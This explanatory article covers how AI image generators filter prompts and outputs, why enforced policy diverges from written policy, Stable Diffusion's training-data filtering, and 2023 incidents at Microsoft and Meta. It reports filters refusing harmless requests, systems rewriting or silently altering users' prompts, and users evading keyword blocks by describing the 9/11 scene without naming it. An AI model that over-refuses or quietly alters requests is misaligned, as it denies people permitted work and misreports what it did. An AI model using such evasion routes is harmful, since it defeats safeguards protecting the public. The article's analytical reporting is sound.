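# Disturbing and absurd pictures from AI image generators, and the gap between written and enforced content policy

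## How a prompt becomes a picture, and where the rules apply

An image generator is a model that produces pictures from a prompt, which is a text request, sometimes with a picture attached. Well-known generators include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and those that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI offer inside chatbots and other products. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users were generating 4 billion pictures a week.

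Generators sometimes answer an ordinary request with a picture that is grotesque, violent, sexualised or mocking. They also refuse requests their makers meant to allow, and people use them in ways their makers didn't plan for. The companies publish rules about what users may make, but what the systems draw and refuse often doesn't match them. Knowing roughly how a generator works and where a company can step in helps explain why.

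### Learning from captioned pictures

A developer starts with a very large collection of captioned pictures. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, the company trained the models described there on public internet material, data from partners, and material from users and hired trainers. Before training, it used automatic classifiers to reduce the amount of harmful or explicit material, a step known as training-data filtering.

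In training, the model receives a caption and a damaged or partial version of the matching picture, and predicts what is missing. The training program compares the prediction with the real picture and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After enough repetitions, those numbers form a statistical summary of which shapes, colours and arrangements go with which words. In probability notation, the model approximates p(x | c), the distribution of pictures x given a caption c.

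Each generated picture is a sample from that distribution, so repeating a prompt gives different pictures, some typical and a few odd.

A sample prompt in *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, asks for a children's book drawing of a veterinarian listening to a baby otter's heartbeat through a stethoscope. The prompt doesn't specify the vet's age, sex, skin colour or clothes, the room, the light, or whether the otter looks content. The model has to fill the whole frame, so it supplies missing details from associations it learned in training. If most training pictures with "veterinarian" in the caption showed a white coat and a steel table, the drawing will probably have them too.

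Generators fill in details that the prompt leaves out, which usually makes them pleasant to use. But they learn which details go together from their training pictures, including details the captions never mentioned. If a harmless word often appeared with violent or sexual pictures, using it in a prompt can introduce some violent or sexual content. A generator on its own produces a picture even from an empty prompt, relying entirely on learned associations.

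Generators produce the sample in different ways. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, each picture is blended with random speckle (noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise, where a shrinks from 1 towards 0 as b grows from 0 towards 1), and the model learns to predict the noise from the blend and the caption. To generate a picture, the system starts with pure noise and gradually removes the predicted noise, often over dozens of steps, so the whole picture becomes clear at the same time. An autoregressive model instead produces image tokens, small coded pieces of a picture, in sequence. It gives each possible next token a probability based on the prompt and all previous tokens, picks one, and repeats until the set is complete and a decoder can turn it into pixels. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 used diffusion; OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) introduced an autoregressive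 successor inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's guide lists 272 tokens for a low-quality square picture from the early models of that family and 4,160 for a high-quality one. Both methods draw samples, so both use learned associations to fill in what the prompt leaves out. Many systems also apply guidance, a calculation that pushes the picture towards the prompt and away from what the model would draw without it. Some accept a negative prompt, which is text describing what the picture should move away from.

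### One request, from typing to screen

Few users of a commercial product interact with the image generator directly. The company puts other software around it, and that software applies most of the rules.

Some products begin with prompt rewriting, in which the system expands or changes the user's request before the generator receives it. Microsoft, which offered OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through its cloud service until March 2026, gave an example in *Prompt transformation*. A language model turned the six-word request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" into more than eighty words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, the water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. So before the generator started, a second model with its own associations had chosen many of the details the user had left open.

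Microsoft gave two reasons for rewriting prompts: richer prompts make better pictures, and the rewriting model's instructions steered requests away from public figures, copyrighted characters and categories such as violence. Customers could not turn the rewriting off. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum entitled *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one user wanted a simpler picture and added an instruction not to revise the prompt, but the system revised it anyway. Nobody in that exchange had asked for anything objectionable, yet the system still generated the picture from text the user had not written.

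For the steps after that, OpenAI published a fairly clear account in April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has no separate rewriting step, though it does describe a "thinking mode" that can search the web and work a basic prompt up into a fuller plan for the picture. The checks run in this order:

1. Before the request reaches the image model, safety classifiers (programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden) assess it. If they judge that it breaks the rules, the system refuses.
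2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and pictures on their way into the generator, and can stop the process there.
3. The generator draws the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture. If the picture breaks the rules, the user never sees it.

Steps 1 and 2 are prompt filters, which check the request before a picture exists. Step 4 is an output filter, which checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The skyline should pass all of them. A system needs both kinds. The generator samples, so an innocent prompt can yield a bad picture, and only a check on the picture can catch that. A prompt filter avoids generating pictures the company would discard, and it can take into account a stated purpose that the finished picture may not reveal.

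According to the card, OpenAI also trained the thinking mode to turn a request that breaks the rules into a safe one and draw that, instead of refusing or blocking the request. This seems sensible for a plainly forbidden request, but if the system misreads an innocent request as forbidden, the user may have no sign that it was changed.

By September the order of checks had not changed. OpenAI described the arrangement for Images 2.5 as resting on the same foundations, with two relevant differences. Language models now make the first check on the request, where the April card had classifiers. The system also now assesses a supplied picture and its accompanying text together, looking for malicious edits. This closes a gap, because a snapshot of a neighbour and the words "make this a police mugshot" are each harmless but together make a false accusation. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November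 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for that model.

A user whose request is refused often can't tell which check blocked it. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can receive a label, "input" or "output", and a broad category such as harassment or violence. OpenAI advises them to keep the refusal message they show their own customers generic in most cases.

### Written policy and enforced policy

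The written policy is the set of rules a provider publishes about what people may make with its system. The enforced policy is what the system actually produces and refuses. Outsiders can only work out the enforced policy by sending prompts and recording what comes back. One organised way to do this is red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it break its own rules.

No company writes its enforced policy down in one place, and doing so would be hard because the policy results from the training data, the rewriting step, each filter and the chance involved in sampling. A prompt that yields an acceptable picture nine times may yield an unacceptable one on the tenth, so the enforced policy is probabilistic, unlike the written one, which classes content as permitted or forbidden. In the April card, OpenAI reported that it had stopped judging pictures mainly by matching them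 to a list of categories and now looked more at the real risk of harm from the result. A change like that can alter what users can obtain even if the published rules stay the same.

The two policies can come apart in four ways. The sorting is this reference's own, and all four examples are invented.

- The written policy is silent. A user asks for a birthday cake and gets one with human teeth, and no rule mentions cakes, teeth or disgust.
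- The written policy forbids something that the system produces. The rules ban gore, and a request for a pirate ship returns a beheading on deck.
- The system refuses or distorts something that the written policy allows. The rules permit medical illustration, and the system rejects a nurse's request for a diagram of a breast examination.
- The written policy allows something that the provider later regrets. The rules permit caricature, users cover a town in pictures of its mayor as a rat the week before an election, and the company bans caricatures of candidates.

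A refusal like the nurse's is called over-blocking, which means refusing a request or picture that the written policy allows. The right fix depends on the kind of gap. When the system produces what the rules forbid, the company needs better enforcement, and rewriting the rules won't help. But the filters may have worked perfectly if the rules allowed what the company now regrets, and then someone has to decide what the rules should have been.

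Which kind of gap a case belongs to often depends on how broadly one reads a vague clause. If the rules for the cake had included a ban on "shocking content", a strict reader would say the system had broken them, while a relaxed reader would say they still didn't cover teeth. One kind of gap can also lead to another. A company that finds beheadings in its pictures of pirate ships may tighten the filter until it refuses pirates altogether.

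### What a stricter filter costs

That last step is close to unavoidable, even for a careful company. A typical filter scores each request or picture by how likely it is to break the rules, and the company picks a threshold at which the filter refuses. Forbidden and permitted items can get similar scores because they can look alike. A surgeon's drawing and a gory picture, for example, may both contain a lot of red. Wherever the company puts the threshold, the filter will allow some forbidden items and refuse some permitted ones.

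Take 10,000 requests, of which 100 break the written policy and 9,900 do not. The figures are illustrative and describe no real product.

| The filter refuses at a score of | Forbidden requests it misses | Permitted requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 20 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 (1%) |
| 0.5 or more | 5 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 (5%) |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 15 more violations but also refuses 396 more permitted requests, about 26 for each extra violation caught. At the stricter setting, roughly five in every six refusals are mistakes, even though the filter judges 95% of permitted requests correctly. This happens because permitted requests so outnumber forbidden ones that even a small error rate among them accounts for most refusals. At billions of pictures a week, one wrongful refusal per thousand would come to millions.

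Whether stopping 15 violations is worth 396 refusals depends on what the violations are. Someone who is refused a picture of a pirate ship loses a minute, while a sexual picture of a real person harms someone who may never have used the product. A company can reasonably accept a great deal of over-blocking in categories like that, but it would be odd to accept as much for cartoon pirates. Adding another filter in sequence catches violations that the others missed, but it also adds wrongful refusals. Reducing both errors at once requires a filter that better distinguishes violations from acceptable content, which may be part of why OpenAI moved its first check to language models.

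Published figures mostly measure how often the filters miss forbidden pictures. In its April test, OpenAI found that the prompt and output checks together caught 96% of the forbidden pictures made in standard mode, but it had written every prompt in that test to provoke a violation. The main results in the September card come from the same sort of prompt. Such tests can't show how often the filters refuse legitimate requests.

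OpenAI lets developers choose between a standard filter, which limits some material that may be unsuitable for younger users, and a less restrictive one. The same usage policy applies to both settings, so one written policy is enforced in two different ways. In a forum thread titled *API Issue*, a developer using the less restrictive setting complained that the system blocked requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. The developer had asked for six pictures and received only an error with the labels "output" and "sexual", and thought that either the model had drawn something bad or the filter was stricter than ChatGPT's. The developer would have needed to see the pictures to tell which explanation was right, but an output filter withholds them.

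## Stable Diffusion, 2022 to 2024: filtered training data and distorted bodies

OpenAI runs its output filters on its own computers, where users can't switch them off. Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as a free download for people to run on their own machines, so any check that came with it was in effect optional.

Version 1 came with an output filter called the Safety Checker. According to the version 1.4 documentation that the hosting company DeepInfra republished, it compared each finished picture with a fixed set of unsuitable concepts, which the developers hid to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. But users could easily disable the filter, as Andy Baio pointed out in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022). Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums for sexual pictures made with the model. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski,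 2023) used other classifiers to measure unsafe pictures because the built-in filter flagged too many harmless ones.

In November 2022 Stability AI moved its content control into the training data, which users couldn't change. It removed suspected nudity and pornography from the data for version 2.0, so that the model would have few such images to learn from. The founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, and a company can't check what people make with a model it has given away. Fortune (2022) also described Stability AI's choice as one between stopping people from generating children and stopping them from generating pornography.

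Some users called this censorship, and a group named Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that anyone could download the model and train it further on sexual pictures, and that adding material to a model was much easier than removing it. The data filter therefore set a default for version 2.0 that users could change with some effort.

Stability AI used the other kinds of filter on its hosted service, where it could run them itself. It checked both prompts and finished pictures, and blurred or blocked whatever it flagged. In *Understanding Content Filtering and Safeguards at Stability AI*, a support page from June 2024, Lopez acknowledged that the filters sometimes flagged innocent requests and said the company didn't charge for pictures blurred by mistake.

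### A cut-off of 0.1, then 0.98

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web pictures compiled by the nonprofit LAION. That was too many to sort by hand, so LAION built a classifier to flag unsafe ones. According to NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, a guide to using the classifier, a model called CLIP first reduces each picture to a list of numbers that summarise its content, and a small neural network then turns the list into a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Pictures that score above the chosen cut-off are excluded from the training data.

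Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off for version 2.0 as 0.1 and calls it "conservative". The score doesn't seem to be the probability that a picture is pornographic. Baio and the programmer Simon Willison built a tool for browsing 12 million of the pictures used to train version 1, along with their scores. They found that even pictures scoring 0.9999 rarely contained nudity, according to 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI*. Their sample consisted of pictures with high scores for visual appeal, so the rest of the collection may have been different. Still, if harmless pictures often scored 0.9999, a cut-off of 0.1 must have discarded a great many of them.

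The filter was probably most likely to remove pictures of people, since a swimmer looks more like a nude than a mountain does. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes a million training pictures.

| Type of picture | In the collection | Discarded with a cut-off of 0.1 | Discarded with a cut-off of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude or sexual | 30,000 | 29,700 | 24,000 |
| Clothed people lying down, or people in swimwear | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
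| Other ordinary pictures of people | 250,000 | 90,000 | 2,500 |
| No people | 700,000 | 14,000 | 700 |

The strict cut-off removes nearly all the nudes, along with 108,000 ordinary pictures of people. Compared with the lenient cut-off, it removes 5,700 more nudes and 103,500 more ordinary pictures, about 18 for each extra nude. It also disproportionately removes pictures of people lying down or in swimwear. These make up 7.4% of the ordinary pictures of people before filtering and 1.2% after, so the model has very few examples to learn from.

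When a data filter wrongly discards a picture, the user gets no error message, as they would with a wrongful refusal, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the model draws something in that area badly. Users soon complained about version 2.0's pictures of people, and on 7 December 2022, about two weeks after the release, Stability AI replaced it with version 2.1. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get people of similar quality. The same data had improved buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. For version 2.1, Stability AI made the filter less aggressive to reduce false positives, and reported better anatomy and hands.

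The new cut-off was 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, an adapted copy of the original. Stability AI took the smaller version 2.0 model, which had trained for 1.4 million steps on the strictly filtered pictures, and trained it for another 220,000 steps with the looser cut-off. Less than 14% of the total training therefore used the larger selection of people, but the company still reported a visible improvement.

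This is the best evidence from any release that a data filter can spoil pictures of people, but it doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because version 2.0 also replaced the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* describes the new encoder as the most relevant change in the release, and Mostaque blamed it for the disappearance of some artists' styles. The new encoder may also have made people harder to prompt for, but it can't explain why bodies improved in version 2.1, which kept it.

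Extra training is harder to rule out. Stability AI listed more data, more training and a looser filter as the differences between the two versions, but published no comparison with a model that had the extra training and the old filter cut-off. The model cards for versions 2.0 and 2.1 both warn that "faces and people in general may not be generated properly", so the warning is not evidence that the stricter filter in 2.0 caused the distortions.

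### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Users complained again, about worse errors, in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The company had advertised the model as overcoming the usual faults in hands and faces. Within hours, Reddit users were sharing the images it produced when asked for a woman lying on grass. Arms and legs were tangled, merged or attached to the torso in the wrong place, often in an otherwise convincing photorealistic image of a lawn. Upright portraits usually came out much better.

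The request broke no rule. In its model card for version 2, Stability AI had told users not to create disturbing pictures intentionally, and these users had created them by accident. The system distorted something that the written policy allows, which is less obvious than a refusal because the user still receives a picture.

Many users blamed missing anatomy. Their argument went roughly like this:

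1. Stability AI filtered nudity out of the training data, and the filter probably took many ordinary pictures of reclining or lightly dressed people with it.
2. The model therefore saw few examples of how shoulders, hips and knees fit together when a body isn't upright.
3. Asked for a reclining body, it assembled one from the poses it had seen more often, and the parts didn't fit.

Version 2.0 made this explanation believable, and the company had confirmed that it filtered sexual content for version 3 too. But it published no cut-off this time, so outsiders couldn't estimate how many ordinary pictures the filter had removed. A model could also have trouble with reclining bodies without any filtering, because photographs mostly show people upright, and a person on the ground may appear sideways, upside down or foreshortened.

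One alternative explanation for the distorted bodies was the model's size. Medium had about 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the largest model in the family had 8 billion. Stability AI offered the larger model only as a paid service at the time, and several users who compared the two found that it drew reclining people better. If both models had learned from the same filtered pictures, missing data couldn't fully explain the distortions, but the company never publicly established that they had.

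Other users suspected a fault in training. They thought Stability AI had released the model before it was ready, or had tuned it afterwards to avoid nudity and damaged its ability to draw bodies in the process. Like the complaint about filtered data, the second suspicion also involves a safety measure, but safety tuning changes a model that has already learned from its pictures, so it could do a different kind of damage.

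Stability AI admitted the failure without naming a cause. In July 2024 it acknowledged that Medium hadn't met users' expectations and promised a better version. When it released Stable Diffusion 3.5 that October, it conceded that Medium hadn't fully met the company's own standards either. The new Large model had about 8 billion parameters and the new Medium about 2.5 billion. The company added query-key normalisation, which makes training more stable by limiting the size of the numbers a model uses to relate parts of the picture and the prompt to each other. It also reported changes to the new Medium's architecture and training method.

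Users generally found that version 3.5 drew bodies better, though not perfectly. These repairs fit the explanations based on size and training. They don't rule out the data explanation, because Stability AI still used filtered data and didn't disclose whether it had loosened the filter again, as it had for version 2.1.

### Training the same model on different shares of unsafe pictures

Comparing releases can't show whether filtering the training data caused the distorted bodies, because a company changes many things between releases. A controlled experiment trains the same model several times and changes only the training pictures. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, May 2026) reports such an experiment, but it studied how unsafe training pictures affect unsafe output and did not look for distorted bodies.

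The researchers collected 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators, and sorted them with a classifier called LlavaGuard. It labelled 96,000, or 1.2%, as unsafe in one of nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. They trained a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, of the same broad type as Stable Diffusion 3, on different mixtures of these pictures. One mixture had no pictures labelled unsafe, and another had the original 1.2%. For two more, they repeated the pictures labelled unsafe until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the total. They trained each model for 100,000 steps with the same settings.

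Each trained model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard then classified the pictures as safe or unsafe. The experiment measured how the unsafe share of the generated pictures changed with the unsafe share of the training pictures.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, provoking prompts | Unsafe output, harmless prompts |
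|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off. The researchers summarised the relationship with the curve q = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16), where p is the percentage of training pictures that are unsafe and q is the percentage of output that is unsafe. As p increases from 0, q rises from 16.6% towards about 27%. It gets halfway there at p = 1.2%, the share in the original collection. Reducing unsafe training pictures from 10% to 5% therefore lowers unsafe output very little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few per cent.

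The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of 1 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When they shrank the collection to 1 million but kept the unsafe share at 1.2%, unsafe output was 21.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant change. They also doubled the length of training to test whether more exposure to unsafe pictures would have the same effect. With an unsafe share of 0.6%, unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

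Re-scoring the output with three other classifiers showed the same pattern, although their figures for the fully filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Random variation between training runs was also fairly large, but the fully filtered model still produced less unsafe output on average over five runs, at 17.7% compared with 21.8% for the model trained on the original mixture.

Filtering therefore reduces unsafe output, but about a sixth of the pictures were still unsafe when LlavaGuard had found nothing unsafe in the training data. To check whether the filter had missed some unsafe training pictures, Friedrich and colleagues discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged and trained again. The rate fell only to 13.6%. Training on 1.5 million filtered web photographs gave 23.1%, so the artificial training pictures weren't the cause. A model three times the size produced unsafe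 pictures at about the same rate as the original. The researchers' explanation is that the generator combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures. The result also depends on chance. When they ran 256 prompts 16 times each on the fully filtered model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe picture, about 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did.

Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, which was trained to suppress unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 9.6%. But when the researchers trained the fully filtered model further on about 3,000 attractive and entirely safe pictures, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They think the extra training made the model more capable and realistic in general. This may also explain part of a wider trend they report. Across 17 downloadable generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, unsafe output rose by about six percentage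 points a year, while nudity stayed flat.

Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content most consistently, yet the fully filtered model still produced nudity in 2.7% of its pictures, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on the original mixture. If a model trained on no pictures labelled as nudes can still draw some, then the popular idea in the Stable Diffusion dispute that a model can't draw what it has never seen is too simple.

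Filtering had no measurable effect on quality. The fully filtered model scored 28.1 and the original 27.9 on a standard measure that compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better). But nobody counted limbs or checked joints, and the filter removed only 1.2% of the pictures, compared with 15% for the strict cut-off in the invented example above. The researchers discarded a share close to 15% for their four-classifier test, but their published quality comparison doesn't cover that model.

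### What safety tuning costs harmless prompts

Overall measures can also miss the kind of damage that users complained about. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, July 2026) showed this for safety alignment, which means changing a finished model, or how it runs, to steer it away from unsafe pictures. The researchers applied eight existing methods for suppressing sexual content to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave each version about 4,000 harmless prompts. A separate model then answered more than 25,000 questions about the pictures, such as whether they showed the right objects in the right number and colour.

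On the detailed questions, the unmodified model scored 76.3 out of 100, and the eight altered versions scored between 60.1 and 74.8. Prompts designed to produce nudity succeeded 1% of the time with one altered version, DES, compared with 67.6% for the unmodified model. DES also scored better than the unmodified model on the standard measure of overall quality. But its score on the detailed questions fell to 71.6, and its score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1, even though the food prompts didn't ask for anything close to the blocked material.

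Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder, which represents each prompt as a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together. Tuning that moves unsafe prompts towards safe ones can also pull harmless prompts closer to each other, until the generator becomes less reliable at distinguishing "three dogs" from "two dogs". The researchers measured this crowding by the points' average squared distance from their centre. Tuning reduced it to 80% of its original value with DES and to 72% with another method, AdvUnlearn, which scored only 63.1 on the detailed questions.

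This loss seems at least partly avoidable. The researchers added one penalty for crowding and another for changing which prompts were neighbours. Their version scored 75.4 on the questions and let through 1.2% of the prompts designed to produce nudity. The same approach did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it let through 12.2% and lowered the score from 79.1 to 75.7.

The methods in this study adjusted a model after training or steered it while it generated images, so the results can't show what filtering the training data does. They make the suspicion about safety tuning in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium more plausible, but don't show that Stability AI did any. They also weaken the reassurance in *No Safe Dose*, because Friedrich and colleagues relied on the same kinds of overall measure that improved or barely changed when DES got worse at food.

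### Whether filtering causes grotesque bodies

The claim is generally wrong. Stable Diffusion 1 had no comparable filter on its training data and was notorious for extra fingers, so a model can draw distorted bodies without such a filter. Version 2.1, which was trained mostly on strictly filtered pictures, scored 79.1 on the detailed questions before any safety tuning, against 76.3 for version 1.4. On questions about activities, it scored 72.3 against 68.2. The two models differ in many other ways, but if filtering out nudity did general and lasting damage, one would expect version 2.1 to score lower.

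The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a filter that discards many ordinary pictures of people makes a model worse at drawing people. Stability AI's account of version 2.0 supports this, though extra training may explain some of the improvement in version 2.1. If this is right, losing the pictures of swimmers and sunbathers did much more harm than losing the nudes, and a more accurate classifier could keep nudity out with much less damage to the model's ability to draw bodies.

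For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, even the narrower claim is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to train the same model separately on two image collections that differ only in whether they include ordinary pictures of reclining and lightly dressed people. They would then prompt both versions for people lying on grass and have human reviewers count the arms and legs. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models and generated pictures to researchers, so someone could start by counting limbs in those pictures.

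## Microsoft's image generator, 2023 to 2024: cartoon attacks and violent scenes from ordinary words

Microsoft kept its image generator on its own computers, so it could change the filters overnight, whereas Stability AI could not recall the models it had given away. Microsoft changed its filters repeatedly in late 2023 and early 2024 as embarrassing pictures reached the news.

Microsoft launched the service in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator, a free tool inside its search engine. At the end of September it moved the tool to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's new model, and early in 2024 it renamed it Designer, or Copilot Designer, to match its AI assistant Copilot. In October 2023 users deliberately made tasteless pictures with harmless-sounding requests. From December a Microsoft engineer warned that typing a couple of ordinary words could produce violent or sexual pictures even for people who didn't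 want them.

### Cartoon characters in the cockpit

On 30 September 2023 someone posted a picture on Twitter of the cartoon characters Tom and Jerry, apparently taking part in the 11 September 2001 attacks on New York's World Trade Center. Know Your Meme's *Bing AI Characters Doing 9/11* (2023), an entry in an encyclopedia of internet jokes, lists it as the earliest known example, with 66,000 likes in a week. Within days other users had made pictures of anime heroes and Lego figures at the controls of the hijacked planes. Samantha Cole, a reporter at the technology site 404 Media, made similar pictures of the children's characters Kirby and SpongeBob SquarePants.

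Microsoft had blocked the obvious words, so "9/11", "twin towers" and "World Trade Center" all returned errors. Kotaku (2023) reports that "terrorism" was blocked too. Users got around this by describing a scene without naming the event. According to MobileSyrup, 404 Media's request didn't name a city, yet the towers in the picture looked like the World Trade Center. If so, the generator added the most offensive detail itself, based on what it had learned about planes and pairs of tall buildings from its training pictures.

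The cartoon pictures passed two checks, which the investigative group Bellingcat identified by experiment in *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023). A prompt filter, apparently a fixed list of keywords, refused requests with words such as "Hitler" or "torture". An output filter sometimes withheld a picture after the generator had started work on it.

DALL-E 3, the new model, made the problem worse because it was good at drawing complicated scenes. Bellingcat gave prompts for several such scenes to DALL-E 3 and three competing generators, and the competitors often got them wrong, leaving out a figure or writing a character's name on a flag. A joke that depends on who is sitting where and what is outside the window needs a generator that can put all the parts in the right places.

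### Why a word list can't catch the scene

A simple word list refuses any prompt that contains a listed word. That works when a single word is enough to identify a forbidden request. But the cartoon scene is offensive only when a plane, two towers and a cheerful pilot appear together, and a list of single words can't specify a combination.

Microsoft could have added one of the words, such as "plane", to its blocklist. Suppose that 10,000 requests mention a plane and 20 of them are for the forbidden scene (these numbers are invented). Blocking "plane" would stop those 20 but also refuse the other 9,980, including requests for holiday posters and birthday cards for pilots.

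Blocking combinations of words would do less damage, but there are far too many to review. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 167 billion sets of three. Even a well-chosen rule would block some innocent pictures. For example, a rule against a cartoon character, a plane and a skyscraper in the same prompt would block a picture of Snoopy, the *Peanuts* dog who imagines he is a fighter pilot, flying past a Manhattan skyscraper. It would also miss prompts that used different words for the same three things.

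An output filter that looks for blood, nudity or weapons doesn't help much here, because the picture has none. Someone who had never heard of the 11 September attacks would see a smiling pink creature flying a plane near some tall buildings. Kotaku made roughly this point, arguing that the pictures weren't really of the attacks and that people supplied the missing context themselves.

In the Tom and Jerry picture, for example, the prompt visible in the screenshot named the attacks, which suggests that Microsoft hadn't blocked the term yet. The prompt asked for the pair to stop the attackers, but Know Your Meme describes the result as Tom and Jerry flying planes on 9/11. A cartoon mouse in that cockpit looks like a hijacker to anyone who knows about the attacks, whatever the user typed.

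How bad the picture is also depends on what viewers know. In the same week, users of the forum 4chan were making antisemitic caricatures with the same tool, and Bellingcat found one that showed an Orthodox Jewish man carrying out the attacks. The scene is almost the same as Kirby's, but changing the pilot turns a sick joke into propaganda that blames a real group for mass murder. Cole wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that she had no problem with people making joke pictures like Kirby's, and that Kirby in his cockpit was now her desktop background. To block the propaganda but allow the joke, a filter would have to take into account the history, the caricature and the picture's purpose.

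### Refusals of cats, cakes and the tool's own pictures

*Controversial creation* (Walia, 2023) reported that by 6 October Microsoft was blocking more prompts connected with the twin towers. A Microsoft spokesperson told Bellingcat that some people were using the tool in unintended ways and that the company was adding "guardrails and filters" in response.

Users with no interest in the attacks soon had their own prompts refused. International Business Times' *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* gives two examples, a cat dressed as a cowboy and a man smashing up a server rack with a sledgehammer. In PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’* (2023), one user recalled asking for people dancing on a cake and getting a woman in a ballerina dress standing next to one. The user said the system then refused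 a prompt describing that same picture.

Image Creator even withheld pictures it had made from its own prompts. Users could press a "surprise me" button to have the system choose the prompt, and TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI’s Image Creator* cites an estimate from the news site Windows Central that the system withheld the resulting picture about a third of the time.

Most people took this as proof that the filter was absurdly strict, and they were probably right. But users couldn't see the withheld pictures, and some may have been unpleasant. That possibility seemed more plausible two months later.

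Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who answered complaints on X, called the refusals "weird" and said he was checking. Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft* reported that the company was looking into improving the tool's moderation. A user had already shown Parakhin a content warning for the single word "Bing" the day after the tool opened in March, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator actually flagged "Bing" with a content warning*.

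Some blocks were hard to explain even as caution. 404 Media found that the tool refused "Julius Caesar" but accepted Caligula, Nero, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. Perhaps Caesar's name tended to produce images of his stabbing. A list that someone extends after each complaint will look arbitrary anyway, because it leaves out equally bad names that nobody tried.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had both kinds of failure within about a month. In early October 2023 it began offering AI-generated stickers, small cartoon pictures that people create from a typed phrase and send in a chat. Vice reported that the Montreal artist Pier-Olivier Desbiens had used them to make child soldiers, a Nintendo character with a rifle and a naked Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. According to DailyAI, Tama Leaver, an internet researcher at Curtin University, noticed that Meta's filter blocked a child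 with one kind of weapon but allowed a child with another, which is the usual weakness of a word list. These users were all trying to get objectionable pictures. But in November Bhuiyan (2023), in *Meta faces allegations of racism against Palestinians over WhatsApp's AI sticker generator*, reported that the word "Palestine" could return a gun or a boy holding one, while "Israeli boy" returned children reading and playing football. None of the Palestinian prompts mentioned a weapon, though the results varied between users.

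### Shane Jones's complaint

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, did red-teaming but had no part in building the image generator. In early December 2023 he reported what he called a vulnerability in DALL-E 3 that let him bypass some of its safeguards. Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He deleted the letter after Microsoft's legal department demanded it.

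On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to lawmakers about this. OpenAI told GeekWire that it had investigated his report immediately and found that the technique didn't bypass its safety systems. Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues* reports that Microsoft said much the same about its own filters. Both companies may have been right, but Jones's next complaint didn't depend on bypassing any safeguards.

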